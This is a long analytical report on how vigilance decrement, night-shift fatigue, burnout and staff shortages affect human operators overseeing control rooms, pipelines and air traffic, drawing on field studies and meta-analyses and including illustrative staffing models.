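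A higher threshold for reporting a signal may come partly from experience. Watchers tend to overestimate at first how often signals will appear, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate discuss an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this account. In a control room where emergencies are years apart, operators have plenty of time to learn that an odd reading is almost always harmless.

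### How far do the laboratory results carry over?

Some features of control rooms should make the vigilance decrement smaller than in the laboratory. After reviewing the evidence in 1971, Broadbent expected no decline in detection when a signal stays on until someone notices it, as many control-room alarms do. Operators also take phone calls and talk to each other, and a phone call restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. The decrement therefore seems more likely to affect warnings that come without an alarm, such as a slow drift in a tank level or a brief flicker on a trend display, during hours when nobody calls.

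In other respects, control-room operators could do worse than the experiments suggest. Mackworth's volunteers watched for two hours, while an operator may be on a twelve-hour shift in the middle of a week of nights. Classic experiments often used about 30 signals an hour, so their observers had far more to keep them attentive than an operator who waits months for a serious fault.

Methods that make laboratory measurements more precise can also make them less realistic. Researchers need enough false alarms to calculate sensitivity, so some designed tasks to provoke them or asked for a confidence rating after every event. Harry Jerison, an early vigilance researcher, resisted advice to do this. He argued that real watchers raise few false alarms, and that changing this might remove what made the task worth studying. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* notes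 that many laboratory tasks are boring and involve little work, so it is unclear how well they predict behaviour in busier settings. The experiments are good evidence that fatigue and long watching can cause misses, but they are a poor guide to how many such misses to expect in a particular control room.

### What operators' own ratings and tests show

Field studies have tried to fill this gap. The larger one, *Controller Alertness over the Shift* (Terranova and Gibson, 2019), had more than 750 pipeline controllers in 77 control rooms in the United States, Canada and Australia rate their alertness every hour over four 12-hour shifts. The scale, adapted from the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Controllers rated themselves alert (1 to 3) in 82% of the 62,376 hours rated between 2011 and 2019, and sleepy (7 to 9) in only 2%. Ratings tended to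 worsen during the shift and recover in the last hour or so.

The figures are probably too reassuring. Sleepy controllers still ran pipelines for about 1,250 hours, or 2% of the total. The average also combines day and night shifts. Alert hours on day shifts made up 44% of the total and alert hours on night shifts 39%, so if the hours were split evenly, controllers felt alert for about 88% of the day shift and 78% of the night. The controllers rated their own alertness for a consultancy that works for pipeline companies, and people short of sleep judge their own condition badly. A quarter of those surveyed reported that they were not always alert and vigilant on the job.

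In *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness*, Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues (2016) tested 60 male control-room operators at a petrochemical complex in southern Iran. The men worked seven 12-hour nights, then seven 12-hour days, then had seven days off. They took three computer tests half an hour before the shift and again right after it.

| Test | Before night | After night | Before day | After day |
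|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory: score on 120 digits | 104.8 | 94.6 | 106.1 | 102.0 |
| Attention: responses to the wrong digit | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Attention: targets missed | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Simple reaction time (milliseconds) | 227.5 | 244.4 | 227.6 | 254.8 |

Working memory fell by about 10% over the night shift and 4% over the day shift, but the difference between shifts was not significant once the researchers adjusted for scores before each shift. Reactions slowed over both shifts, slightly more on the day shift. The clearest difference between night and day was in attention errors. After a night shift, the men made more than twice as many responses to the wrong digit as before it, while the number of missed targets hardly changed. They were responding when they should not have, which fits the false starts of sleep-deprived volunteers. Watchers in vigilance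 experiments instead become reluctant to respond.

The men might still have missed warnings at the desk. The attention test showed 150 digits at about three every two seconds, so it ended in under two minutes, far too soon for a vigilance decrement to develop. The men also took it in a quiet room away from their screens, with an experimenter watching. Neither study counted the warnings that operators missed at work, which would be the most direct evidence.

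### Accident risk by hour and by night

Accident records are closer to real consequences, but most concern other jobs. Kazemi and colleagues cite an accident risk 28% higher on night shifts than on day shifts, and 28% higher in 12-hour shifts than in 8-hour ones. Risk also rises over a run of nights, by 17% on the third and 36% on the fourth. The systematic review *Shift and night work and long working hours* reports a larger effect of long hours, with twice the risk at around 12 hours as at 8. Both results could be right if the doubling applies to the last hour and the 28% to the whole shift, which includes the safer early hours. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003) finds that safety also declines between one rest break and the next, so a long night with frequent breaks might be safer than a shorter one without them.

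The evidence from hospital records is less uniform. In *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, staff were no more likely to be injured during a night shift (odds ratio 0.98) but were more likely to be injured on a shift that followed one (1.33). *Permanent night work and risk of injuries*, a payroll study of nurses and assistant nurses, found that people who worked only nights had about the same overall risk as people who worked only days, while nurses who rotated through days, evenings and nights had a 20% higher risk than permanent night workers. Changing schedules may do more harm than night work itself, though the difference may also arise because people who tolerate nights badly avoid permanent night jobs. Injuries are a weak proxy for missed warnings, since an operator who overlooks an alarm is usually not hurt.

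### One night, hour by hour

The causes combine over a single shift, as in the following example of an operator at the Iranian complex on the fourth of his seven nights. The events are invented, but the sleepiness scores are Kazemi and colleagues' averages for all 60 men, on the same kind of nine-point scale that the pipeline study used.

The men averaged 5.8 hours of sleep when they worked nights and 7.0 when they worked days. At the night-shift average, an operator who goes to bed at about 08:00 wakes just before 14:00. After three such sleeps, he has slept over three hours less than he would have when working days.

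At 19:00 the operator has been awake for five hours, and his body clock is helping to keep him alert. The average score is 1.7, between very alert and alert. At the handover, a colleague tells him the level gauge on one column has been reading slightly high since maintenance. The average score is 1.9 by 21:00 and 2.2 at 23:00, almost the same as in the middle of a day shift. By then the contractors have gone home and the phone has stopped ringing.

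From here on, his body clock no longer helps him stay alert. The score reaches 3.4 at 01:00 and 4.5 at 03:00, when he has been awake for 13 hours and has watched the same screens for eight. At 04:40 the liquid in the column really does begin to rise, but not yet far enough to set off the alarm. He normally checks the trend every few minutes, but this time his attention lapses and he skips a check. When he sees the higher reading, he remembers the faulty gauge but not how large its error was supposed to be. Cutting the flow would disturb production, and odd readings have always turned out to be nothing, so he waits. He is still awake, but fatigue has made him slower to notice the change, less able to understand it and worse at deciding what to do.

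Sleepiness peaks at 05:00, when the average score is 5.2. Scores vary widely, so some of the men probably score 7 or above, which means sleepy. At 05:10 the high-level alarm sounds and stays on. The operator responds, since tired people seldom miss a continuous alarm for long, but he has already lost half an hour and is more likely to choose the wrong valve if he hurries.

When the day crew arrives at 07:00, the average score is still 5.1, with little sign of the late recovery that the pipeline controllers reported. The operator has been awake for 17 hours and still has to explain the column to his relief, then drive home with a raised risk of a crash. He may have been worse off at this hour on the first of his seven nights. If he got up at 07:00 the previous morning and didn't nap, he had been awake for 20 hours by 03:00 and 24 by the end of the shift. His sleep debt was smaller that night,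 though, and it will have grown further by tomorrow.

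## What does burnout do that a night's sleep does not repair?

A week off should be enough for the operator at the Iranian complex to recover from most of his sleep loss, but probably not from burnout. Burnout could also damage oversight in ways that lost sleep does not, by changing what an operator bothers to report and how willing he is to step in.

### Demands, resources and the control desk

In 2001, Demerouti and colleagues proposed the job demands-resources model, a widely used account of how burnout develops. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as time pressure, complicated tasks or responsibility for lives. Resources help people to meet the demands or make the effort feel worthwhile, and include knowledge, support from colleagues and a say in how to do the work. High demands drain energy and lead mainly to exhaustion. A lack of resources leads mainly to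 disengagement, a withdrawal from the job that is close to cynicism. People with enough resources can meet heavy demands without becoming exhausted.

Control-room operators answer for the safety of thousands of people, and even a quiet hour gives them little rest. They have little discretion because procedures prescribe many of their actions, software does most of the controlling, and they cannot choose when the work arrives. Their success is also nearly invisible, since nothing happens on a good shift. The model therefore predicts both exhaustion and cynicism among them, unless training, colleagues and managers make up for these conditions.

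How operators see a demand may matter as much as its size. Mangory, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*, cite findings that demands people see as challenges are associated with more engagement, while those they see as hindrances can increase burnout. Operators could see a difficult restoration after a storm as a challenge, but they would almost certainly see a screen full of false alarms as a hindrance.

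The broadest test of the model in relation to safety is *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), a meta-analysis that pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 people from several industries. Hazardous and complex work was associated with more burnout. Knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment were associated with more engagement and also less burnout, so the two paths are less separate than the basic model implies. Burned-out people worked less safely, and engaged people worked more safely. A supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry, but the most important demand differed between industries.

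There is less evidence on how cynicism develops than on how exhaustion does. *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* includes nine studies of low job control and exhaustion, with 19,769 participants. It includes only four studies of low control and cynicism, with 1,396 participants, and one of low control and reduced accomplishment, with 123. Research on control rooms has the same gap. Wang and colleagues based their interviews with Chinese reactor operators on the job demands-resources model, but six of the seven stressors they found are demands. Only poor communication resembles a missing resource, so the interviews provide little evidence on whether operators feel that managers support or listen to them.

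### Exhaustion and slower thinking

The best evidence on how burnout affects thinking comes from people whose burnout is severe enough to need treatment, which researchers call clinical burnout. *Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (Gavelin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 17 studies that gave standard mental tests to 730 patients and 649 healthy people. The table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations. The third column converts that gap into the share of healthy people who would outscore the average patient, assuming scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The last column is an inference about control rooms.

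| Ability tested | Gap | Healthy people above the average patient | Where an operator needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and speed | 0.43 | 67% | Spotting a change on a display |
| Short-term memory | 0.15 (not significant) | 56% | Repeating back a number |
| Demanding working memory | 0.47 | 68% | Comparing several readings during a diagnosis |
| Executive function | 0.39 | 65% | Dropping a wrong explanation, stopping a habitual action |
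| Memory for events | 0.36 | 64% | Recalling what a colleague said at the handover |
| Acquired knowledge | 0.10 (not significant) | 54% | Knowing how the plant works |

The deficits are small to moderate and are larger in tasks that demand more of working memory. Burned-out operators would probably still know their plant and cope with routine work. They would struggle most in the middle of a complicated fault, when they have to hold several facts in mind to understand the problem and decide what to do. The gap was also larger for remembering to do something later, such as checking a tank again in ten minutes, although the difference from other kinds of memory was not statistically significant.

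Patients may hide part of the damage by trying harder, which would leave them more tired afterwards. This could explain why they report severe everyday problems but score only somewhat worse on tests. A desk operator might likewise perform normally for an hour and be more tired later in the shift.

The deficits can also last far longer than those caused by sleep loss. Gavelin and colleagues cite studies in which patients still had cognitive difficulties several years after treatment, though their other symptoms had improved. *A narrative review of the physiology and health effects of burnout* reports that mental fatigue can persist for up to three years after diagnosis. However, patients with clinical burnout also sleep badly, and few of the 17 studies recorded sleep, so ordinary fatigue may account for some of the gap.

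A more serious difficulty is that these patients are much more ill than most control-room operators. *Cognitive performance in both clinical and non-clinical burnout* compared patients with people who had burnout symptoms but were not patients. Both groups reported cognitive problems, but only the patients did worse on the tests, and only mildly. In *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout*, van Dijk, van Rhenen and colleagues (2020) found poorer working memory in 17 working people with burnout than in 107 healthy ones, but the burnout group was small and also had more sleep problems and depressive complaints. A measurable loss of thinking ability is therefore possible but unproven among operators who are burned out but still on shift.

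### Cynicism, self-doubt and the other parts of oversight

Cynicism could affect oversight without slowing anyone's thinking. Suppose a dispatcher notices that a line sensor is giving wrong readings. She has reported three such faults and heard nothing back, so she works around this one without writing it up, and the next shift trusts the sensor. She might also accept an odd-looking plan from the software, because challenging it means a phone call, an argument and perhaps a form, and she no longer expects the effort to matter.

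Research in other jobs supports the first half of this explanation. *Factors influencing risk perception and nosocomial infection prevention practices of frontline nurses* cites a study in which firefighters with burnout reported fewer safety hazards, used less protective equipment and followed safety rules less. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* found that staff whose senior managers gave little priority to psychological health were more exhausted, had more injuries and left more of them unreported. *Occupational exposure risk perception and its multilevel influencing factors among nurses*, a survey of nurses who sterilise hospital equipment, found that those with more burnout saw less risk in their work. None of these studies concerns automation, so the idea that cynical operators do not challenge the software remains a plausible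 guess.

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Burnout and patient safety* that exhausted staff in an unsafe workplace may instead become hypervigilant. They cite a study of 136 Israeli primary care doctors in which those with more burnout sent more patients for scans and to specialists. The doctors may have been more cautious, or they may have been passing on decisions they no longer felt able to make.

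The second explanation resembles how low professional efficacy might affect work at a control desk. An operator who doubts her own judgement may see a fault clearly and still hesitate to disconnect a line or shut down a unit, particularly if the action is expensive and the evidence incomplete. In signal detection terms, she would raise her threshold for acting without losing sensitivity. A 2023 meta-analysis by Corbeanu and colleagues, cited in *Sensitivity analysis of unsafe behaviors in the spinning and weaving factories*, found that reduced accomplishment had the strongest association of the three burnout dimensions with job performance. It is hard to know how much of this association comes from hesitation, since people who perform badly may also judge their own work accurately.

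Self-doubt seems to be rare among air traffic controllers. *An Exploration of Perceived Stress, Burnout Syndrome, and Self-Efficacy* found that only 5.7% of a group of Polish controllers had a low belief in their ability to cope with difficult demands. The researchers add that an unrealistically high belief can lead to risky decisions, so confidence protects oversight only when it is justified.

### Burnout profiles among Polish air traffic controllers

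One of the few detailed measurements of burnout in a job of this kind also comes from Poland. Makara-Studzińska, Kruczek and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of Occupational Burnout in the Group of Representatives of High-Risk Professions*, sent questionnaires to all 609 controllers at 18 centres in 2019, using the same 6-to-36 burnout scales as the survey of emergency dispatchers described earlier. They then used a statistical procedure to sort the controllers into three groups whose members scored alike.

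| Group | People | Exhaustion | Worsening relations | Ineffectiveness | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers: low burnout | 76 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Controllers: mainly exhausted | 23 | 24.1 | 15.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Controllers: high on most dimensions | 8 | 27.0 | 24.6 | 16.3 | 25.1 |
| Emergency dispatchers, average | 546 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 18.4 |

The table names each group by its scores because the paper uses its own labels inconsistently. About three in ten controllers were in one of the two exhausted groups, but most of these, the group of 23, still felt effective and had fairly good relations with the people they served. If the tracing above is right, both groups would be at risk of slower thinking, but only the other group, of eight, would also be at risk of withdrawal. On average, the dispatchers were less exhausted than these two groups but felt far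 less effective, a difference that a single burnout percentage would hide.

The sample is too weak to support a national rate. Of the 609 controllers, 340 returned the questionnaire and only 106 completed it properly (though the paper's groups add up to 107). Burned-out controllers might have been more likely than others to leave it unfinished, or more eager to answer it. The sorting procedure divides people into as many groups as the researchers request, so it can't show that three distinct types of controller exist.

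Makara-Studzińska and colleagues did not measure how well the controllers worked, and no published study appears to link operators' burnout scores to their measured performance. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that psychological stress accounted for up to 47.48% of errors in human-related incidents at nuclear plants, but stress during an incident is different from burnout, and the figure depends on how investigators assigned causes afterwards. Medeni, Medeni and colleagues (2024) surveyed 201 people at three Turkish plants for *Work-Life Conflict, Burnout, and Associated Factors Among Hydroelectric Power Plant Employees*, but they also relied on questionnaires, and not all the respondents worked in control rooms. The argument that burnout weakens oversight therefore relies heavily on decades of hospital research on burnout and errors.

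### Do burned-out doctors and nurses make more errors?

A 2022 meta-analysis in *The BMJ*, summarised by Advisory Board (2022), covered 170 studies of 239,246 physicians and associated burnout with more safety incidents and poorer care. *Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts* cites an odds ratio of 2.04 for patient safety incidents, or about twice the odds for burned-out physicians. In one survey of 6,586 physicians, those with burnout had 2.22 times the odds of reporting a medical error, compared with 1.38 times for those with fatigue.

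However, the doctors reported most of these errors themselves. Burnout includes a feeling of doing the job badly, so a burned-out doctor may remember more mistakes or judge the same event more harshly. If two doctors each make ten errors, and one recalls eight while the other recalls five, the first appears to have made 60% more errors.

Researchers can avoid this by counting errors in patients' charts or hospital records, and the link then becomes much weaker. Montgomery and colleagues read the individual studies behind eight reviews of burnout and patient safety. By their counts, only 26 of the 231 studies used recorded outcomes, and several of those appeared in more than one review. The results were mixed or showed no link. In one study, burned-out trainee doctors reported making more errors, but the objective measure did not show an increase. Two of the reviews summarised in *Healthcare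 workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* found the same contrast between errors that staff perceived and errors that auditors found in charts.

The largest of the eight reviews, a meta-analysis of 85 studies with 288,581 nurses, shows a similar gradient. Nurses with more burnout rated their hospital's safety climate 0.68 standard deviations lower and left more care undone (0.58). The differences were smaller for medication errors (0.30), infections (0.20) and patient falls (0.12), and burnout was not associated with mortality. According to Montgomery and colleagues, only four of the 85 studies used recorded outcomes. Two of those found no link between burnout and mortality or adverse events, and a third linked exhaustion to more pneumonia and pressure ulcers.

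The fourth study is the most relevant to control rooms. It linked nurses' burnout to failure to rescue, the death of a patient after a potentially treatable complication, even after adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals. To prevent such deaths, staff must notice that a patient is getting worse, understand why and act in time. Good oversight requires almost the same abilities. This is only one study, but it suggests that burnout may harm the handling of rare emergencies more than everyday accuracy.

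Mangory and colleagues found 11 studies that compared doctors' burnout with observed outcomes. Four found a clear link, six found none and one had mixed results. A two-year study of 31 French intensive care units found no link between burnout and medical errors, and a small American study of first-year residents found fewer errors among those with burnout. But Danish family doctors with more burnout had more patients admitted to hospital for conditions that good primary care can usually control.

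Burnout may still be harmful despite these null results. Studies that divided doctors into "burned out" and "not burned out" at a cut-off tended to find no link with errors, while those that kept the full range of scores, or at least four levels, tended to find one. A cut-off discards information and makes a modest effect easier to miss. But in two of the studies that found no effect of burnout, depression predicted errors. In one, which followed trainee children's doctors in three American hospitals, depressed doctors made 6.2 times as many medication errors as the others. Screening control-room operators only for burnout might therefore miss those who most need help.

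### Errors can also cause burnout

Even a reliable link between burnout and errors would not show which came first. Health researchers use the term "second victim" for a staff member psychologically harmed by an error. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may feel guilty for months, sleep badly and begin to doubt her competence, and a questionnaire would then record burnout that the error had caused. The reactor operators in Wang and colleagues' study similarly described the frustration and extra work that follow a mistake.

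Cognitive problems might also lead to burnout. *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout* describes a vicious circle in which people who find it hard to concentrate, make decisions or manage their time struggle more at work, burn out, and then find these things even harder. The studies that Gavelin and colleagues pooled tested people only once, so their results can't show whether the cognitive problems or the burnout came first.

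Following the same people over time helps show whether burnout comes before errors. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes a study in which 836 Japanese physicians completed a burnout questionnaire and later reported their errors. High exhaustion at the start was associated with 2.34 times the rate of later errors, and high depersonalisation, the medical form of cynicism, with 2.72 times. Because burnout was measured first, it is less likely that the later errors caused it. But doctors who had made many errors before the study may have started it burned out and continued to make them, and the errors were again self-reported. Such studies are also uncommon, as 81 of the 85 studies of nurses collected data at only one point in time.

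A third possibility is that the same working conditions cause both burnout and errors. In a survey of nearly 8,000 surgeons, those who reported a recent major error worked an average of 63.5 hours a week, compared with 58.9 for the rest. Long hours can exhaust a surgeon and cause a slip on the same day, even if exhaustion from past months plays no part. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that burnout is better understood as a sign of strain in the whole organisation than as a direct cause of harm. They cite a study of Swiss intensive care units, where units with more exhausted staff had higher death rates than expected, although their patients did not stay longer.

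Counselling a burned-out dispatcher would make the grid safer if burnout itself causes errors. But if thin staffing causes both the burnout and the errors, counselling might make her feel better without reducing the risk.

### From the ward to the control room

Burnout could have a larger or smaller effect in control rooms than in hospitals. A nurse performs dozens of tasks a day that can go slightly wrong, and auditors can find the mistakes in the charts. Automatic equipment often corrects an operator's small errors, so a study of the same size would find fewer of them and could miss a real effect. Cynicism may also affect the work differently. In medicine it is largely detachment from patients, and Mangory and colleagues suggest that doctors' duty to put patients first may preserve the quality of care when they are overworked. A dispatcher never meets the people whose power she protects,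 so her cynicism is more likely to concern her equipment and managers, which may make it easier for her to let a problem go.

Incident records could also mislead in a control room. Montgomery and colleagues warn that a rise in recorded incidents may mean that staff are detecting or reporting more of them. A control room manager would have a worse problem if cynical operators stopped reporting near misses, because the most burned-out crew could then have the cleanest record.

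Researchers could avoid most of these problems by using simulators. Reactor operators already train on full-scale replicas of their control rooms, where instructors can stage the same fault for every crew and time how long each takes to notice, diagnose and correct it. Researchers could add a burnout questionnaire and a depression scale, test the crews after several nights of good sleep, and repeat the exercise a year later. The results would show whether burned-out operators oversee a plant less well than their colleagues even when rested, and whether the burnout or the poor performance came first.

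## What happens to a control room when experienced operators leave?

When a few operators resign from a small control room, the rest can end up working longer weeks, as in the earlier four-desk example. Training a replacement can take years, and the longer hours may drive more people to leave in the meantime.

### The arithmetic of three desks

The figures in this example are illustrative. A desk that needs watching day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year. After leave, sickness and training, an operator can spend about 1,730 hours a year at it, so each desk needs about five people. A room with three desks needs 26,280 hours, or about 15 people. Overtime makes up whatever they cannot supply in their normal hours:

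overtime per person = 26,280 ÷ number of operators − 1,730

| Qualified operators | Overtime per person, hours a year | Extra 12-hour shifts a year | Overtime share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22 | 2 | 1% |
| 13 | about 290 | 24 | 14% |
| 11 | about 660 | 55 | 28% |

The first two departures add about 270 hours a year to each remaining operator's workload, and the next two add about 370 more, because fewer people have to cover more vacant shifts. With 11 operators, each works slightly more than one extra shift a week.

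The result depends heavily on how many hours each operator is actually available. If that figure were 1,600, a room with all 15 operators would already need about 150 hours of overtime from each. Planners in real control rooms disagree about how much time to allow for absences and other duties. The FAA accounts for leave, training and other duties with an availability factor, which it cut from 2.14 to 1.87 in its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. If its staffing targets are proportional to this factor, the cut alone reduced the number of controllers needed for the same traffic by about 13%.

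Air traffic managers who are short of staff can delay flights. In September 2026, unplanned absences left eight of Sydney Airport's 49 controllers unavailable, and about a third of inbound flights were late one morning (John, 2026, *Why $148,000 pay can’t fix the air traffic controller shortage*). Grid managers who are short of dispatchers cannot delay the evening peak in electricity demand, so they have to use overtime or combine positions.

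### When a shortage feeds itself

People who work overtime month after month lose sleep and days off. Some become exhausted and leave, and the others then have to work even more. The FAA describes much the same process in its plan, attributing fatigue, burnout and poor retention to chronic overtime, but it gives no figures for how many controllers have left for this reason.

A simple model shows when such a loop would run out of control. It has two lines:

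operators next year = operators now − leavers + (pass rate × recruits hired L years ago)

leavers = operators now × (basic leaving rate + extra leaving rate per overtime hour × overtime per person)

Suppose that 5% of operators leave each year for ordinary reasons, and that every 100 hours of overtime per operator adds two percentage points to that rate. On average, the room would then lose 0.8 operators a year with a full crew of 15, 1.4 with a crew of 13 and 2.0 with a crew of 11. More operators leave as the crew shrinks, even though fewer remain.

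The room therefore has a tipping point. If one recruit qualifies each year, the room recovers when it has more than about 14.4 operators and shrinks when it has fewer. If two qualify each year, the tipping point is 11.

When an operator leaves, there is one fewer person who might leave later, which at a 5% leaving rate means 0.05 fewer leavers a year. But the remaining operators must share another 1,730 hours of overtime, which means 0.35 more leavers a year if every 100 hours adds two percentage points to an operator's leaving rate. If recruitment is steady, the shortage keeps growing when the overtime effect is the larger of the two. With a 5% basic rate, the two effects balance when 100 hours of overtime add about 0.3 percentage points to the leaving rate. Below that level, the shortage stops growing, though the room may remain below full strength. If 100 hours added only 0.2 points and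 seven recruits qualified every ten years, the room would settle at about 11 operators.

The training delay matters because the number of qualified operators keeps falling while the recruits learn. Suppose the room has fallen to 13 operators and has been hiring two recruits a year, half of whom qualify. Its managers now double recruitment to four a year. The table shows the average number of qualified operators afterwards, assuming the same leaving rates as in the first example.

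| Years after recruitment doubles | Training takes 1 year | Training takes 3 years | Training takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 15 (full) | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 15 (full) | 12.4 | 9.6 |

If training takes one year, the control room is fully staffed again within five years. If it takes three years, staffing falls to 11.4 operators, then recovers very slowly. If it takes four years, staffing drops below the tipping point of 11 before the extra recruits qualify, and it keeps falling even though the managers doubled recruitment promptly.

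Training also takes experienced staff off the desks. A room that takes on four recruits a year and trains each for three years can have 12 trainees at once, about one for every qualified operator. If each trainee took an experienced operator away from the desk for 100 hours a year, the tipping point would rise from 11 to about 11.8, and the room with three-year training would not recover either.

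The model leaves out much of what managers can do, such as raising pay, rehiring retired staff or combining positions. In the model, overtime only drives people away, though some operators may welcome the money. The FAA spent $259 million on controllers' overtime in 2025, roughly $20,000 for each controller at its facilities.

American data fit the loop only loosely. The FAA's overtime rate rose from 2.0% in 2010 to 7.3% in 2025, which in the three-desk room would mean about 14 operators instead of 15. Resignations, dismissals and deaths together averaged 85 a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), from the National Academies. The FAA projects about 165 a year from 2026 to 2028. Overtime may explain part of the increase, but 165 is only about 1.5% of the roughly 11,000 certified controllers, who have good pensions to lose if they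 resign early. If the loop exists among them, it is probably slow. Operators who can easily find similar work elsewhere might respond more strongly to the same hours.

### How long replacements take to qualify

Most new American controllers spend several months at the FAA's academy and then train at the facility where they will work. There they start in classrooms and simulators, then handle live traffic with an experienced controller supervising. They qualify on one position at a time until they can work them all. The process takes two to six years from application, according to *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Of the people who applied without experience between 2017 and 2022 and started at the academy, about 43% were no longer controllers or trainees by 2024.

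Air traffic controllers are taking longer to train, and more trainees are failing. The National Academies found that 81% of the 2010 intake became fully certified, compared with 61% of the 2019 intake, of whom another 7% were still in training. At the centres that handle aircraft at cruising altitude, the average training time rose from 3.1 to 4.3 years. Some facilities lose far more trainees than the average. According to union figures reported by The Spokesman-Review, 45% failed to certify at the Oakland centre and 69% at a busy New York facility.

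Hiring more people may lower the pass rate. Failures at the FAA's academy have tended to rise with class size, perhaps because larger classes include applicants who scored lower on the entrance test. The FAA plans to hire 6,900 trainees between 2026 and 2028 and expects to lose 5,307 people in that time, more than half of them in training. It projects that the number of certified controllers will rise by only 618, though many of the new trainees would qualify after 2028.

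The National Academies calculated how much time trainees spent controlling traffic at the control tower in Austin, Texas, to weight them properly in a headcount. New arrivals worked 19% as many hours controlling traffic as a certified controller, and trainees close to full qualification worked 65% as many. By this measure, the tower's 42 staff were equivalent to about 37 certified controllers. The calculation covers only hours, not how well trainees handle unusual situations compared with veterans.

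A short-staffed facility probably trains people more slowly. Managers may put trainees on positions they have already mastered instead of teaching them new ones. Retired controllers can teach in classrooms and simulators, but only current controllers can supervise live training. FAA officials told GAO that short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to release experienced people to teach at the academy.

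However, the National Academies found little sign of such a slowdown across the system. They sorted facilities into five groups by the share of their controllers who were fully certified. Average training times, from the group with the lowest share to the highest, were 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 years. These averages include only trainees who succeeded, and they could hide delays at the largest centres, where training has become longer. Still, they give reason to doubt that a shortage of qualified staff always slows training.

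Training times in other countries are similar. Canadian controllers need 18 to 30 months of training, according to CityNews' *Nav Canada faces air controller shortage as travel season dawns* (2026). In South Africa, getting from the end of school to working a position alone takes three years, according to Business Day's *Skills exodus imperils air traffic control* (2025).

Grid and nuclear companies do not appear to publish comparable completion rates. Begley's undated article *How do you replace the retiring experts?* describes training at Midwest ISO, which then ran the grid in 15 American states and part of Canada. Many of its roughly 80 control-room staff were close to retirement, and experienced outsiders often turned down its offers because they did not want to move so late in their careers. The company instead recruited engineering graduates, who sat beside a retiring operator every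 other week. It expected training to take 18 months, but most finished in six.

That is much faster than in air traffic control, but the programme had produced only seven operators, four of whom had already been interns, and they learned three of the room's six jobs. They had qualified, but operators at a Vermont utility estimated that becoming an expert takes seven to nine years in the control room.

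### Recruiting from other countries

A control room can avoid some of this delay by hiring people who have already done the job elsewhere. About 80% of American recruits with earlier experience, most of them from the military, become certified, well above the rate for other recruits. Several countries have begun to look for experienced controllers abroad. In September 2026, Australia's air traffic service advertised for them, offering a work visa and a route to permanent residence, while Qatar was recruiting controllers from Australia. John, citing a Reuters report from November, adds that Canada had used an outside firm to hire eight foreign controllers and that South Africa had lost 28 controllers in eight months. The United States cannot hire foreign controllers because the FAA may employ only citizens in the job.

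Hiring controllers from abroad can relieve one country's shortage by worsening another's. The country that trained the controller usually pays the full cost of the training and then has to train a beginner as a replacement. The controller also has to learn the new airspace. Even within the United States, a certified controller who moves to another facility needs about a year and a half to requalify. About 700 make such a move each year, so roughly 1,050 should be requalifying at any time, and the FAA counted 1,001 in September 2025. A controller who moves between countries could need at least as long, and until they requalify, neither country has them working as a fully qualified controller.

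A shortage of air traffic controllers can be hard to judge from outside because totals can hide gaps in particular grades. MyBroadband's *Alarm bells about flight safety in South Africa* lists target and actual numbers for three grades of controller. Together they had 349 people against a target of 382, or 91%. But the lowest-numbered grade had only 115 of the 153 people it needed, or 75%, while the next had 47 against a target of 31. South African controllers are licensed for particular stations, so a surplus at one doesn't readily fill a gap at another.

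The country's exit figures are also hard to reconcile. According to TopAuto, the exit rate fell from 6.3% to 2.2% by the end of the 2025/26 financial year, after the service introduced a retention scheme. But 28 departures in eight months would be about 8% of 349 controllers. Departures may have risen again, or the two figures may cover different periods or groups of staff.

Nav Canada, which runs Canada's air traffic control, was short about 200 controllers in May 2026 and about 170 in November, with more than 2,100 on staff. Delays caused by staffing and airspace limits fell by 85% from one summer to the next, according to CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026). The shortage shrank too little to explain that drop. The company had also rehired more than 50 retired controllers, paid staff extra to work high-demand shifts and restricted time off at peak periods. The last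 two measures rely on existing controllers working when they might have rested. If the extra work wears them out, some could resign later and widen the shortage again.

### What leaves with an expert

A control room loses something when a veteran operator retires, even if a replacement starts the same day. Researchers have studied this loss by asking how experienced grid operators make decisions.

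According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, experienced operators work largely by recognition. They see a situation as an example of a familiar type, which suggests an action. They then imagine carrying it out and, if the result looks acceptable, go ahead without comparing a long list of alternatives. Grid operators can also test the action in software that simulates the network.

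Suppose the voltage at a substation begins to sag on a hot evening. A veteran recognises the pattern from earlier summers, when air conditioners across one suburb drew heavily on a long line. She considers switching in equipment to support the voltage, remembers that this raised it too far at a neighbouring station last time, and chooses a smaller step. A newcomer can run the same software and will probably find a safe action eventually, but the software doesn't identify the most likely of several causes, and he has fewer past evenings to compare with this one.

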